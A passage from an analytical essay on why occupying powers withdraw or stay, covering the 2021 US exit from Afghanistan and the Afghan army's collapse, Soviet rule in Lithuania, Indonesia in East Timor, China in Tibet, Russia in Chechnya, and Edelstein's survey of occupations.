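In February 2020 President Donald Trump's administration signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, the capital of Qatar. The United States promised to withdraw all its troops by 1 May 2021, and the Taliban promised to stop terrorists from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. President Joe Biden later said that the Taliban had also agreed to leave American forces alone as long as the United States kept to the deadline. The Afghan government did not take part in the talks. The agreement provided for the release of 5,000 Taliban prisoners but did not require the Taliban to reach a settlement with the government, and they kept attacking its army.

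Only 2,500 American troops remained when Biden took office in January 2021. In April he announced that they would start leaving on 1 May and be gone by 11 September, a date he later brought forward to 31 August. On 8 July he told reporters it was "highly unlikely" the Taliban would end up "owning the whole country". The Taliban took almost all of it in an eleven-day offensive, according to VOA, and entered Kabul on 15 August. President Ashraf Ghani fled. Biden sent 6,000 troops to hold the airport while aircraft evacuated more than 120,000 people. A bombing there by the local branch of the Islamic State killed 13 American service members, the only Americans added to the death toll after April.

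### A smaller stake or a bigger war

Biden's speeches contain two explanations for the withdrawal. One is that the United States had so little left to gain in Afghanistan that staying was not worth even a small sacrifice. In April, in *Remarks by President Biden on the Way Forward in Afghanistan* (2021), he said that the country had gone to war to punish al-Qaeda and prevent another attack, and had done both by the time it killed bin Laden in 2011. He argued that terrorist groups had since spread to many other countries, so it made little sense to keep thousands of troops in just one country. He also said that other problems mattered more, including competition with China and the pandemic. In August, in *Remarks by President Biden on the End of the War in Afghanistan* (2021), he said he believed the United States would never have invaded Afghanistan if al-Qaeda had attacked from Yemen instead.

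The other explanation is that American losses were low only because the United States had promised to leave. Some of Biden's critics pointed out that no Americans had died in combat for a year and concluded that staying would carry little risk. Biden replied in July, in *Remarks on United States Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021), that the Taliban had stopped major attacks on American forces because of the Doha agreement and would have started again if he had broken it. He said the remaining 2,500 troops would then have needed reinforcements. In August he described the choice as one "between leaving or escalating", and said escalating would mean sending tens of thousands more troops back to war.

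Biden was defending an unpopular decision and had reason to make the alternative sound worse. His commanders thought that staying would require far fewer troops. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate hearing in September 2021 that he had favoured keeping 2,500, a number that "could bounce up to 3,500". General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, had also recommended 2,500, and in the autumn of 2020 he had wanted 4,500, according to Good Morning America. Biden had earlier told an interviewer that he could not recall anyone giving him such advice. Axios' *Top Pentagon officials grilled on Afghanistan* (2021) reported that the commanders had expected the Afghan army to collapse if the troops left.

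The years just before the truce are the best available guide to what staying would have involved. The Taliban were attacking American forces freely in 2019, and about 20 Americans died, which suggests losses closer to what the commanders expected than to what Biden did. But the United States had 13,000 troops there that year and carried out 7,423 airstrikes, the most since at least 2009. By 2021 the Taliban held or contested nearly half the country and were, Biden said, stronger than at any time since 2001. A force of 2,500 could probably not have stayed that small for long once the Taliban resumed their attacks, though that falls well short of showing that tens of thousands would have been needed.

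The commanders also did not claim that a small force would win. Milley conceded to Senator Elizabeth Warren that the war would probably have ended the same way whenever the Americans withdrew, as her office reported in *At Armed Services Hearing, Gen. Milley Concedes That Outcome in Afghanistan Would* (2021). On this view, a few thousand troops could have postponed a Taliban victory for as long as they stayed, at a modest annual cost. Whether that was worthwhile depended on how much the United States valued keeping the Taliban out of Kabul.

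The shrunken stake therefore seems to better explain why American leaders wanted to leave. Trump had decided to leave before there was any truce, and he agreed to the truce as part of leaving. Biden, as vice president, had argued against a large war in Afghanistan more than ten years before the truce. The Doha agreement better explains why the United States left in 2021 rather than years later. Earlier presidents could put off the decision, and Biden complained in April that saying "not now" was how the war had lasted so long. The deadline meant he could no longer quietly do the same, because leaving the troops in place would have restarted the fighting.

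More evidence may come from the Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up in 2021 to study the whole war. The commission told Congress in August that it had interviewed 307 people and received White House documents on the Biden administration's deliberations during the withdrawal (Afghanistan War Commission, 2026). It was still seeking other records on how the government planned the withdrawal. Its final report is now due in August 2027, according to *A Statement From The Co-Chairs Of The Afghanistan War Commission* (Chaudhary and Jackson, 2026).

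#### Little opposition at home

This war caused little of the division at home that Mack expected. Carter Malkasian, a historian who spent years in Afghanistan as an American adviser, writes in *The American War in Afghanistan* (2021) that the war "warranted few protests, no counterculture, and no meaningful political opposition". Engelsberg Ideas' *The forgotten Forever War* describes the public mood as "pessimistic, but resigned". Few young Americans had to fear being sent there, since the draft had ended and less than 1 per cent of Americans were serving.

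If anything, politics at home kept the troops in Afghanistan. Malkasian thinks presidents found leaving more dangerous politically than staying, because voters would blame them for any terrorist attack that followed. He also suggests that generals, who put avoiding defeat ahead of the country's other interests, may have lengthened the war. A president's stake in avoiding blame could thus outweigh the country's small stake in the war. The United States withdrew when two presidents in a row were willing to risk that blame. The withdrawal fits the general argument about stakes, and Biden's list of rival priorities is much what Mack would have predicted, but no movement at home forced either president to withdraw.

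America's allies had even less at stake. Conrad Crane, a military historian, heard officials from most of the European countries that had sent troops speak at a conference in 2019. He recalled that none of them cared about Afghanistan itself, and that their countries had gone there to show the United States that they were dependable.

#### Whether the threat was real

A government acts on what it believes is at stake, and it can be wrong. Five years after the withdrawal, writers disagree about whether the United States misjudged the stakes in Afghanistan. Barndollar (2026) argues in *Five Years Later, Biden Was Proven Right in Withdrawing From Afghanistan* that the country did not become a haven for global terrorism. Malkasian (2026) goes further in *The Afghanistan Reckoning*, calling the threat that kept Americans there exaggerated.

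In *Carter Malkasian is Wrong About The Taliban (Again)*, a veteran of the war who blogs as grumpycombatveteran replies with a 2024 assessment by United Nations monitors. They found that al-Qaeda was still working with the Taliban and rebuilding, and that it still intended to carry out large attacks but could not yet do so. He accepts that al-Qaeda has not struck the United States since 2021. Five years without an attack are weak evidence that the American stake was small, because attacks on the scale of 2001 are so rare that long gaps between them are normal.

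### What the Taliban fought for

In a book he finished before Kabul fell, Malkasian argues that the Taliban won largely because they could inspire people to fight for Islam and against foreign occupation, while a government allied with foreigners of another religion could not. He calls this a necessary but not sufficient condition of the American defeat. He therefore thinks the American presence made it harder for the Afghan government to stand on its own, whatever strategy the Americans used.

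His evidence comes largely from Afghans. He speaks Pashto, the main language of the south, spent 47 months in the country, and used Taliban poems, magazines and biographies that few Western historians had read. He also quotes Abdul Razziq, the police chief who held Kandahar against the Taliban for years, as admitting that "Taliban morale is better than government morale", though Razziq had every reason to claim the opposite. In a 2015 survey, 65 per cent of Afghan police said they served out of love of country, but only 11 per cent had joined to fight. When President Hamid Karzai publicly refused to sign a security agreement with the United States in 2013, a political leader in Kandahar said that Karzai had been "America's slave" and was now strong.

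Two political scientists rejected the argument in *Roundtable XXIII-44* (O’Connell, Crane and colleagues, 2022), a collection of scholars' reviews of the book. Paul Miller, who had worked on Afghanistan in George W. Bush's White House, thought that Malkasian had taken the Taliban at their word. Malkasian had cited a 2009 poll in which 56 per cent of Afghans expressed sympathy for the Taliban. Miller pointed out that the question concerned "armed opposition groups", and that large shares of Uzbeks and Tajiks, who mostly opposed the Taliban, had also said yes. By 2019 the figure was 13 per cent, and Miller observed that the Taliban won when they were least popular.

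Malkasian replied that he had never based his argument on popularity. He wrote that more Afghans liked the government and more were willing to serve it, but more were willing "to kill and be killed" for the Taliban.

The death toll allows a rough check. The Nation's *Our Foreign Policy Elite Has Learned Nothing From Afghanistan* repeats an Associated Press count of 66,000 dead among the Afghan army and police and 51,000 among the Taliban and other insurgents. The higher government total, taken alone, counts against Malkasian, but the insurgents lost more relative to their size. In July 2021 Biden put government forces at 300,000 and the Taliban at about 75,000. Insurgent deaths equalled about 68 per cent of that strength and government deaths 22 per cent, yet the insurgents had still found men to replace their dead. The comparison is crude, because both forces changed in size over twenty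 years and the government's rolls included soldiers who did not exist. It supports the claim that the Taliban could bear heavier losses, but does not show why.

Sanctuary in Pakistan is one alternative explanation. Miller pointed to Malkasian's own finding that most Taliban foot soldiers came from refugee camps there, which makes it less likely that they were farmers provoked by American raids. The journalist Carlotta Gall, in *The Wrong Enemy*, treats Pakistan as the real culprit. Malkasian accepts that Pakistan's help was important but thinks it cannot explain the defeat alone. Religion and anger at foreigners help a movement hold out longer by raising the losses it will accept, and a refuge across the border helps by reducing the losses it has to take. The Taliban had both, and the evidence does not show how they would have done with only one.

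Other critics put more weight on what the Americans did. The political scientist Dipali Mukhopadhyay argued that the United States had fought its own war of vengeance and never seriously tried to build a sovereign state. American officials interfered so much in Afghan politics that no president could govern. She added that any people, not just Afghans, would resent foreigners who broke into their homes. Malkasian agreed, but said this resentment could still be a powerful motive. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) blames the United States for failing to help Afghans develop a cause of their own, which left the Taliban without a rival. Malkasian's view is similar, but he doubts that foreigners could have supplied such a cause.

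Miller considered Obama's public timetable for withdrawing the surge troops one of the most damaging decisions of the war, and thought the Taliban's resolve would have been easier to overcome without it. He also blamed the United States for neglecting reconstruction and state-building from the start. Malkasian conceded that the timetable may have been unwise, but he found good evidence that the Taliban already expected the Americans to leave, and far too little that they would have given in without a timetable. Judging by the other wars, he is probably right. The North Vietnamese and the Algerian nationalists waited out their opponents without a published withdrawal date.

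### Why the Afghan army collapsed

The Taliban outlasted the Americans, but to take Kabul they also had to defeat an Afghan army and police force four times their size on paper. The United States had spent nearly $90 billion on those forces. This was the largest part of a reconstruction effort that cost $148 billion, according to HSToday's *SIGAR Issues Final Report on Two Decades of U.S. Reconstruction Efforts*. SIGAR, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, was an American government watchdog that closed after publishing its final report in December 2025.

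In an interim finding of May 2022, SIGAR called the decision by two presidents to withdraw troops and contractors the "single most important factor" in the collapse. Its fuller account, *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (SIGAR, 2023), explains how the withdrawal contributed. Afghan soldiers had relied on the Americans to prevent large defeats and to make sure their own government paid them. Many took the Doha agreement to mean that the Americans were handing the country to the enemy, and morale fell sharply. American airstrikes, which had helped the army regain territory in 2019, then became far less frequent. In May 2021 the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft at their bases began to leave, although nobody expected the air force to manage alone before 2030. Units that depended on those aircraft for supplies ran short of ammunition, food and water.

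The Afghan forces were weak before the agreement. The Americans had modelled the Afghan army on their own, which made it dependent on skills and equipment that Afghanistan lacked. Because American troops fought better, they often took over difficult missions, and Afghan units missed the chance to learn. Corruption also drained the forces. Task & Purpose mentions "ghost soldiers" whose pay others pocketed. Ghani kept replacing commanders with men loyal to him. The Defense Department disputed some of SIGAR's conclusions. Both it and the State Department had refused the investigators access to their staff, so SIGAR's account relies heavily on former officials, some of whom had reputations to protect.

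Ghani's government had also failed to prepare, partly because it did not believe the Americans would leave, according to *Afghan government didn't think US would actually leave, report finds* (Myers, 2022). An ally that expects permanent protection has little reason to make the painful changes it would need to survive alone. The Taliban expected the Americans to leave and planned for it.

The soldiers still had much to lose. Many had good reason to fear the Taliban, and SIGAR reports that some have since died or gone into hiding. But a soldier in an isolated post also has to guess what everyone else will do. Fighting on may save him if the other posts hold and supplies arrive, but if he expects them to surrender, fighting on will only get him killed, and the Taliban may not offer the same terms next week. Each surrender gives the remaining soldiers more reason to surrender. SIGAR found that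 negotiated surrenders brought down one district after another. The Quincy Institute's *Why Afghan Forces So Quickly Laid Down Their Arms* describes such local "arrangements" not to fight as a long-standing feature of Afghan wars, and also traces the fall of the communist government in 1992 to them.

This is why an army that had lost 66,000 dead could disappear in eleven days, and why the commanders could think that 2,500 Americans, far too few to defeat the Taliban, were enough to prevent a collapse. The troops mattered less for their fighting ability than because their presence led Afghans to expect that aircraft would come and that the government would still be there next month. Even so, AP's *US military leaders favored keeping troops in Afghanistan* reports that the commanders admitted to the Senate that they had misjudged how fragile the army was.

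An occupier that wants to leave a friendly government behind therefore depends on its ally's resolve as well as its own, and the ally's can fail because the occupier's has. Najibullah's government survived for years on Soviet weapons and money after the Soviet army left. Biden also promised Ghani continued funding and equipment, but Ghani's government fell while American troops were still in the country.

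## Occupiers that stayed for decades: the Baltic states, East Timor, Tibet and Chechnya

The stronger side eventually gave up control in Vietnam, Algeria, Portuguese Africa and Afghanistan. These wars attract attention because their outcomes were surprising, and anyone who looked only at them would overestimate how likely occupiers are to withdraw. Mack recognised two exceptions, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, where the Soviet Union used force to keep a communist neighbour under its control.

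In 1956 a revolt in Hungary brought in a government that announced it would leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. Soviet tanks attacked Budapest on 4 November and ended most of the fighting in about a week. Roughly 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers died. In August 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies sent several hundred thousand troops into Czechoslovakia to stop a reform programme. The Czechoslovak government told its army not to fight, and within a week its leaders had signed an agreement in Moscow to reverse much of the reform.

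Mack thought the Soviet Union had a lot at stake in Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovak factories processed Soviet raw materials, and the country's territory led from western Europe directly to the Soviet border. Armies from the west had invaded Russia twice in the twentieth century. Mack thought the main danger for Moscow was that the idea of national self-determination would spread to its other satellites and then to the Soviet Union itself.

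He therefore had two explanations, a high stake and a quick victory. Both factors were present in both cases, so the cases can't separate their effects. He concluded that no model could be flexible enough to cover every conflict of this kind. Places where people fought for years and the ruler stayed anyway are a better test.

### The Baltic partisans

The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, lost them to Germany in 1941 and began to retake them in 1944. The Soviet government said the three countries had joined voluntarily. The Baltic states call Soviet rule an occupation, and the United States and many other Western governments never recognised the annexation.

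The Baltic states gave the Soviet Union ports on the Baltic Sea, and one of the German armies had crossed them on its way to Leningrad in 1941. Stalin wanted the territory itself, an aim he could achieve by brute force, without Baltic consent.

Lithuania had the largest resistance. According to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *War after war* (2022), about 30,000 partisans were in the forests by 1945, facing 60,000 to 70,000 soldiers and other armed men. At first the partisans fought in units of up to 200 and tried to win battles. After heavy losses they split into small groups and hid in bunkers or on farms.

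*Cold War Lithuania* (Reklaitis 2007) uses Soviet police archives to study how the authorities responded to the partisans. The partisans knew they could not defeat the Soviet Union, but hoped it would tire of the war or that Britain and the United States would come to free them. In the winter of 1946–47, many worked on their supporters' farms by day and gathered at night to attack. A Soviet staff officer complained that the authorities controlled the towns while the "bandits" controlled the countryside, where most people lived.

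The security police then turned to infiltration. Major A. M. Sokolov, who had fought a similar insurgency in western Ukraine, formed squads of false partisans. Ordinary recruits were useless because they stole things and wore the partisan emblems wrongly. "We must use former bandits for these groups", he wrote. The squads staged gun battles with Soviet troops to win the trust of farmers, who then led them to the real partisans.

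The most damaging Soviet agent was Juozas Markulis, a doctor whom the police had captured in 1945. He became one of the resistance's senior leaders and urged the others to attack less often. In 1947, an envoy sent by British intelligence to contact the partisans went to Markulis, so the foreign help the partisans were waiting for reached them partly through a Soviet agent. By about 1950, their supporters could no longer tell whom it was safe to feed.

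The Soviet government also deported the partisans' supporters. On the night of 22 May 1948 it deported 39,766 people from Lithuania. In March 1949 it deported 94,779 from the three Baltic republics, according to Communist Crimes' *The March Deportation attempted to intimidate and ultimately Sovietise the Baltics*. Vabamu's *March Deportations of 1949* gives figures of about 43,000 for Latvia, 30,000 for Lithuania and 20,702 for Estonia. The 1949 deportations targeted farmers who resisted collective farming, but they also removed people who could have fed the partisans.

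Reklaitis thinks deportation was Stalin's habitual response to opposition and infiltration was the real innovation, although he accepts that the deportations seriously disrupted the resistance. *The Soviet Counterinsurgency in the Western Borderlands* (Statiev, 2010) also examines the policies Moscow used to win people over. Moscow used all of these methods at the same time, so it is hard to say which weakened the resistance most.

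Even as the resistance weakened, hunting the remaining partisans took many soldiers. In one operation in April 1950, more than a hundred soldiers took seven hours to kill five partisans, who killed or wounded five soldiers. Organised fighting ended around May 1953, when the police arrested the partisans' commander, Jonas Žemaitis. He told the court that "the fight I was leading for nine years will get its results", and a firing squad shot him in Moscow the following year.

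More than 20,000 Lithuanian partisans died, by the ministry's count. Wikipedia's *Guerrilla war in the Baltic states* gives 12,921 dead on the Soviet side in Lithuania and 1,562 in Latvia. Soviet-side deaths in Lithuania came to about 8 a year per million Soviet citizens, slightly more than the 6 a year in Afghanistan. The Soviet Union kept Lithuania but withdrew from Afghanistan, although its losses relative to population were similar.

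Stalin's government was far harsher than Gorbachev's, and 1,400 deaths a year were few compared with the about 27 million Soviet people killed in the war it had just come through. It had also made Lithuania part of the Soviet Union, which the Soviets never tried to do with Afghanistan. Lithuania stayed Soviet for almost four decades after the partisans' defeat. All three Baltic states are now independent members of NATO and the European Union.

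### East Timor, 1975–1999

The Portuguese coup of 1974 also weakened Portugal's control of East Timor, half of a small island at the eastern end of the Indonesian archipelago. Fretilin, a left-wing independence party, won a short civil war there and declared independence on 28 November 1975. Indonesia invaded nine days later and made the territory its twenty-seventh province in 1976, saying that the Timorese had asked to join. The United Nations did not accept the annexation and continued to list Portugal as the administering power.

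President Suharto had come to power in the 1960s amid the mass killing of Indonesian communists, and did not want a left-wing state next door. His generals also feared that an independent East Timor would encourage separatists elsewhere in Indonesia, and later they wanted to protect the army's prestige. But East Timor had only about 650,000 people and little that Indonesia needed, so Indonesia probably had less at stake than the Soviet Union did in the Baltic states.

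The army broke the main resistance in 1977 and 1978. It bombed the mountains where much of the population had fled with Fretilin, then put those who surrendered into guarded camps with too little food. Thousands starved. Soldiers killed Fretilin's leader, Nicolau Lobato, at the end of 1978. Xanana Gusmão rebuilt a guerrilla force during the 1980s, but it had only a few hundred fighters by the time the army captured him in 1992.

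East Timor's truth commission estimated that the conflict caused at least 102,800 deaths between 1974 and 1999, about 84,200 of them from hunger and illness. The total is roughly one death for every six people in the original population. An official Indonesian list names about 3,800 dead on Indonesia's side, many of them Timorese who had joined it. Indonesia's population averaged about 170 million over those years, so its losses were about one death per million people a year.

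East Timor voted for independence in 1999 and became fully independent in 2002. In October 2025 it joined ASEAN, the regional association that also includes Indonesia.

### Tibet since 1950

Part of the dispute over Tibet is whether China is an outside power there at all. The Chinese government says Tibet has belonged to China for centuries and calls the events of 1950–51 a peaceful liberation. The Tibetan government in exile says Tibet was an independent country when Chinese troops arrived. Tibet had run its own affairs since about 1912, but no major power had recognised it as a state, and foreign governments today treat it as part of China.

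Beijing had a large stake in Tibet by either account. Tibet has a long border with India, which China fought in a war in 1962, and several of Asia's major rivers rise there. The Communist Party had also promised to reunite the country after a century of foreign encroachment, so giving up any part of it was politically dangerous.

In October 1950 about 40,000 Chinese troops quickly defeated a Tibetan army of some 8,500. The following May, Tibetan delegates signed an agreement accepting Chinese sovereignty, in which China promised to leave Tibet's political system alone. The Dalai Lama, Tibet's religious and political leader, later rejected the agreement, saying it had been signed under duress.

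Heavier fighting began in 1956, when the party introduced land reform in Tibetan areas further east and moved against the monasteries. The revolt reached Lhasa, the capital, in March 1959. The army crushed it there within days, and the Dalai Lama escaped to India. To make trouble for China, the CIA trained several hundred guerrillas and dropped weapons to them, then supported a base across the border in Nepal. It ended the programme because the United States wanted better relations with China, and Nepal disarmed the last fighters in 1974.

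No reliable total exists for deaths on either side. The exile government has attributed 1.2 million Tibetan deaths to Chinese rule, including those from famine and imprisonment, and China rejects the figure. The writer Patrick French examined the exiles' records and concluded that they did not support the 1.2 million figure, though he did not doubt that the death toll was very large.

China still governs Tibet. The Chinese government points to new roads and railways, higher incomes and longer lives. Exiles and human rights groups describe close surveillance and pressure on Tibetan religion and language. Protests spread across the plateau in 2008, and since 2009 more than 150 Tibetans have set themselves on fire. The Dalai Lama has asked since the 1980s for autonomy within China instead of independence. In July 2025, as he turned 90, he said his office would choose his successor, while China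 insists the choice needs its approval.

### Chechnya

Russia fought two wars in Chechnya, a mainly Muslim republic of about a million people in the North Caucasus. The first ended much as Mack would have expected. Chechen leaders had declared independence in 1991, and Russian troops invaded in December 1994. The war became unpopular in Russia, and in August 1996 the Chechens retook Grozny, the capital. President Boris Yeltsin's government agreed to a truce and withdrew its troops.

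In August 1999 two Islamist commanders based in Chechnya invaded neighbouring Dagestan. Bombs in Russian apartment buildings killed about 300 people the next month. The government blamed militants from the Caucasus, while some critics accused the security services, which denied it. The Russian army went back into Chechnya that autumn. The war now seemed to be about the safety of Russian cities as well as a distant province, and it helped the new prime minister, Vladimir Putin, win the presidency. Russia had the same legal claim to Chechnya in both wars, but its leaders and public saw much more at stake in the second.

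*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) reports that Russia kept nearly 80,000 soldiers in Chechnya, an area about the size of New Jersey. The insurgents abandoned open battle in the spring of 2000 and formed groups of ten to twenty-five. The number of insurgents fell from 10,000 or more at the start to between 500 and 750 in 2005. At least 5,000 Russian soldiers and 15,000 to 25,000 civilians died, and about 5,000 people disappeared.

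#### Did shelling villages work?

Many scholars think that attacking civilians indiscriminately backfires, because it gives people a reason to join the insurgents for revenge or protection. Lyall tested this with 159 Russian artillery strikes on Chechen settlements between 2000 and 2005. Russian forces at two bases shelled 73 of the 147 settlements within range and never hit the other 74.

Much of the Russian shelling was close to random, which reduces the risk that the shelled villages were already more rebellious than the rest. One base fired at unpredictable times and places, as a matter of doctrine, to make movement dangerous. Shelling from the other base was often due to drunken soldiers or accidents. Lyall also paired each shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled, matching them on population, poverty, altitude, recent insurgent attacks and several other features.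 He then counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

| Villages | Average attacks, 90 days before | Average attacks, 90 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Similar but not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 |

Attacks fell by 0.61 in the shelled villages and by 0.10 in the others. Lyall attributes the difference of 0.51, a 24 per cent drop, to the shelling. The strikes in his study killed at least 265 people and wounded 368. He suggests that shelling may have made it harder for insurgents to operate, or led villagers to press them to stop. He calls the practice morally abhorrent and warns against using a 90-day result to predict how wars end.

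Lyall checked whether the insurgents had moved to villages within five kilometres and found no increase in attacks there. But *Random or Retributive?* (2016), an article based on ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages, argues that he looked too soon and too close. It finds that random violence led to attacks in the same area after at least six months. After reprisals against a particular village, avengers waited at least nine months and struck elsewhere to spare their own people.

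Lyall had also tested for slow reactions by measuring the time between a strike and the first attack after it, and the risk was highest in the first two weeks. That test would miss a village that had one attack in the first month and many more a year later, so the delayed revenge seems plausible. But it did not rebuild the insurgency inside Chechnya, which kept shrinking.

#### Handing the war to Chechens

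Moscow also had Chechens do much of the fighting. Akhmad Kadyrov, a religious leader who had declared jihad on Russia in the first war, changed sides in 1999, and Putin put him in charge of Chechnya the next year. After a bomb killed him in 2004, his son Ramzan built up the family's militia, which took in many former insurgents. Ramzan became president of Chechnya in 2007.

Lyall (2010), in *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?*, compared sweeps of Chechen villages by pro-Russian Chechens with similar sweeps by Russians alone. In a sweep, troops surrounded a village and searched it for insurgents. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40 per cent after the Chechen sweeps relative to the Russian ones. Lyall thinks Chechen soldiers could use their family and social ties to identify insurgents, and that villagers took their threats more seriously. The soldiers' own past as insurgents may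 also have helped. He calls the evidence for these explanations tentative.

Some of those threats targeted families. According to Human Rights Watch's *What Your Children Do Will Touch Upon You*, Chechen security forces burned the homes of at least two dozen families in 2008 and 2009 because their relatives were allegedly insurgents. Exile offers little protection from this method, since fighters' parents usually cannot hide in the mountains with them.

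The United States also tried to hand its wars to local armies, in South Vietnam and Afghanistan, and both armies collapsed. One large difference is that Russia never planned to leave. It kept troops in Chechnya and paid most of the republic's budget, so men who joined Kadyrov had no reason to expect Russia to leave soon.

Violence continued after Moscow declared its counter-terrorist operation over in April 2009. Jamestown Foundation's *Upsurge in violence in Chechnya since the counter terrorism operations official end* reports 291 deaths in the next 300 days, twice the number in the 300 days before. In March 2010, bombs in the Moscow metro killed about 40 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stability in Russia’s Chechnya and Other Regions of the North Caucasus*. The fighting later faded, and Small Wars Journal's *The Other Side of the COIN* reports that the conflict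 killed 341 people across the whole North Caucasus in 2014 and about 200 in 2015.

Chechnya is still part of Russia, and Kadyrov sent Chechen units to fight in Ukraine in 2022. Other Chechens fought on the Ukrainian side. Ukraine's parliament declared Chechnya temporarily occupied by Russia, a description Russia rejects.

### How much the rulers had to bear

These cases are a weaker challenge to Mack than they first appear, because the rulers lost few people for their size.

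| Ruler and territory | Approximate yearly deaths on its side per million people at home | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union in Lithuania, 1944–53 | 8 | Kept control until 1990–91 |
| Indonesia in East Timor, 1975–99 | 1 | Left in 1999 |
| Russia in Chechnya, from 1999 | 5 or 6 | Still in control |
| China in Tibet | No reliable figure | Still in control |
| *For comparison:* Soviet Union in Afghanistan, 1979–89 | 6 | Left in 1989 |
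| *For comparison:* France in Algeria, 1954–62 | 75 | Left in 1962 |

None of the occupiers in the first four rows suffered losses like those of France or Portugal. Indonesia comes closest to a counterexample to Mack's argument because it had a modest stake and stayed a long time, but its losses were so light that it looks more like the low-loss occupation in the worked example.

But losses alone do not distinguish the occupiers that stayed from those that left. Russia stayed in Chechnya despite losses about the same as those the Soviet Union suffered in Afghanistan before leaving. All four occupiers that stayed for decades claimed the territory as part of their own country, and it lay on their border or inside it. That suggests they had a high stake in keeping it, but such a claim does not always mean an occupier will stay, since France also claimed Algeria as its own and left.

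These rulers also limited the harm that resistance did to them. The Soviet police turned partisans into agents, Russia recruited Chechens to do its fighting, and Indonesia emptied the mountains by moving people into camps where famine took hold. The Timorese had more at stake than Indonesia did, but they still lost a far larger share of their people than the Vietnamese communists had.

### Exhausted will and change at the centre

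Russia left Chechnya in 1996 because the Chechens had exhausted its government's will to fight, as the Algerians had exhausted France's. The Baltic states and East Timor instead became free after the political systems in Moscow and Jakarta changed. By then, their armed resistance had failed or dwindled, and the occupiers found the occupations bearable.

The change in Moscow began with Gorbachev's reforms. Lithuanians founded a reform movement in 1988, and on 11 March 1990 their new parliament declared independence. The Soviet government responded with an economic blockade. In January 1991 its troops killed 14 people in Vilnius, most of them at the television tower, but it did not follow this with the mass arrests Stalin would have ordered. On 6 September, after the failed coup against Gorbachev, the Soviet Union recognised the independence of all three Baltic states, and by the end of the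 year it had dissolved. The strain of the Afghan war was at most one of several reasons for the change.

The Asian financial crisis of 1997 ruined Indonesia's economy, and student protests and riots forced Suharto to resign on 21 May 1998. The Timorese had played almost no part in his fall. Suharto's successor, B. J. Habibie, needed foreign loans and had no personal stake in the invasion. In January 1999 he offered the Timorese a vote. On 30 August, 78.5 per cent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia, in effect choosing independence. Militias that the Indonesian army had armed then killed more than a thousand people and burned much of the territory, until foreign pressure made Habibie accept an Australian-led force.

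#### What armed resistance added

The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence argues that the partisan war prevented the Soviets from colonising Lithuania easily and kept alive the idea of a Lithuanian state. Population figures from 1989 give this some support, since Lithuanians were still about 80 per cent of their republic's population, while Latvians were only about 52 per cent of Latvia's. But Lithuania also needed fewer workers from elsewhere, because it had a large rural population to fill its new factories. And Latvia and Estonia, which had smaller partisan wars and many more immigrants, became independent in the same month as Lithuania.

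The people who faced Soviet troops in the Baltic states in 1991 had almost no weapons, and the partisans had been dead for decades. East Timor's guerrillas survived and helped show that the territory had never accepted Indonesian rule, but a few hundred men could not have driven the army out. Unarmed Timorese probably did more damage to the occupation in November 1991, when soldiers shot into a crowd at the Santa Cruz cemetery in Dili and a British cameraman filmed it.

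#### National identity and recognition abroad

Keeping a separate identity seems to have mattered more than weapons, because political change in Moscow or Jakarta could free only a people who still wanted to leave. By 1999 many Timorese voters had been to Indonesian schools and could not remember any other government, yet nearly four in five voted against remaining part of Indonesia. The Catholic Church had grown rapidly under Indonesian rule and gave the Timorese an institution that the army did not fully control.

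But a strong identity was not enough to win independence. When Suharto fell, Indonesia faced separatists in Aceh and Papua as well as East Timor. Aceh's insurgents were much stronger than East Timor's, but they settled for autonomy in 2005, and Papua is still Indonesian. The United Nations had never accepted Indonesia's claim to East Timor, whereas foreign governments regarded Aceh and Papua as Indonesian territory. Habibie could therefore let East Timor go as a special case.

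Similarly, the Soviet Union broke up along boundaries already set in law. All fifteen union republics became independent, including those in Central Asia, where few people had demanded it. Chechnya also declared independence in 1991, and Chechens were willing to fight two wars for it, but it was a republic within Russia and almost no government recognised it. The most helpful outside support was therefore the refusal of foreign governments, over decades, to treat the status of the Baltic states and East Timor as settled. This required little of them and achieved much more than sending agents to the Lithuanian forests.

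The two ways foreign rule ends can overlap. The Portuguese captains overthrew their government largely because a colonial war had exhausted them. The Baltic movements benefited from the Soviet Union's weakness, but they also helped break it up by showing the other republics that leaving was possible. East Timor is the clearest case of a people freed by a crisis they had not caused.

New leaders in the occupying state can also relax its rule for a time without giving up the territory. After Mao's death in 1976, China's new leaders reopened monasteries and held talks with the Dalai Lama's representatives. In 1980 the Communist Party's leader, Hu Yaobang, visited Lhasa and criticised the poverty he found. But the party never considered giving Tibet up, and when protests grew in Lhasa it imposed martial law in March 1989, a year before Lithuania declared its independence. Soviet rule of the Baltic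 states ended after about half a century, but the party that took control of Tibet still governs China and has now held Tibet for longer than that.

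## What twenty-four military occupations show

China meant to keep Tibet when it sent in its army. Other powers have occupied countries they intended to give back, and these occupiers should be easier to outlast because they want to leave anyway. In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) examined 24 such occupations since 1815 and judged that 13 had failed. When he published it, the United States had been in Iraq for just over a year, and people often compared its task to the occupations of Germany and Japan after 1945. Edelstein thought those two successes had depended on unusual circumstances.

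### Which occupations count

Edelstein defines an occupation as a state's temporary control of territory over which it claims no permanent sovereignty. The occupier must intend from the start to hand the territory back to a local government, though it need not set a date. He checked the aftermath of every war since 1815 listed in a standard database and looked for occupations that had not followed a war. He then examined what each occupier had planned at the outset.

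This definition leaves out annexations, colonies, and wartime conquests such as Germany's control of France, since Germany had no plans to leave. Edelstein also excluded United Nations administrations, short interventions such as the American invasion of Panama in 1989, and Soviet control of eastern Europe. Some of his choices are debatable. He included the American Philippines, which others might call a colony. He also included Vietnam's ten years in Cambodia but not the Soviet Union's nine in Afghanistan, although in both countries a communist army had installed a friendly government and was fighting rebels on its behalf.

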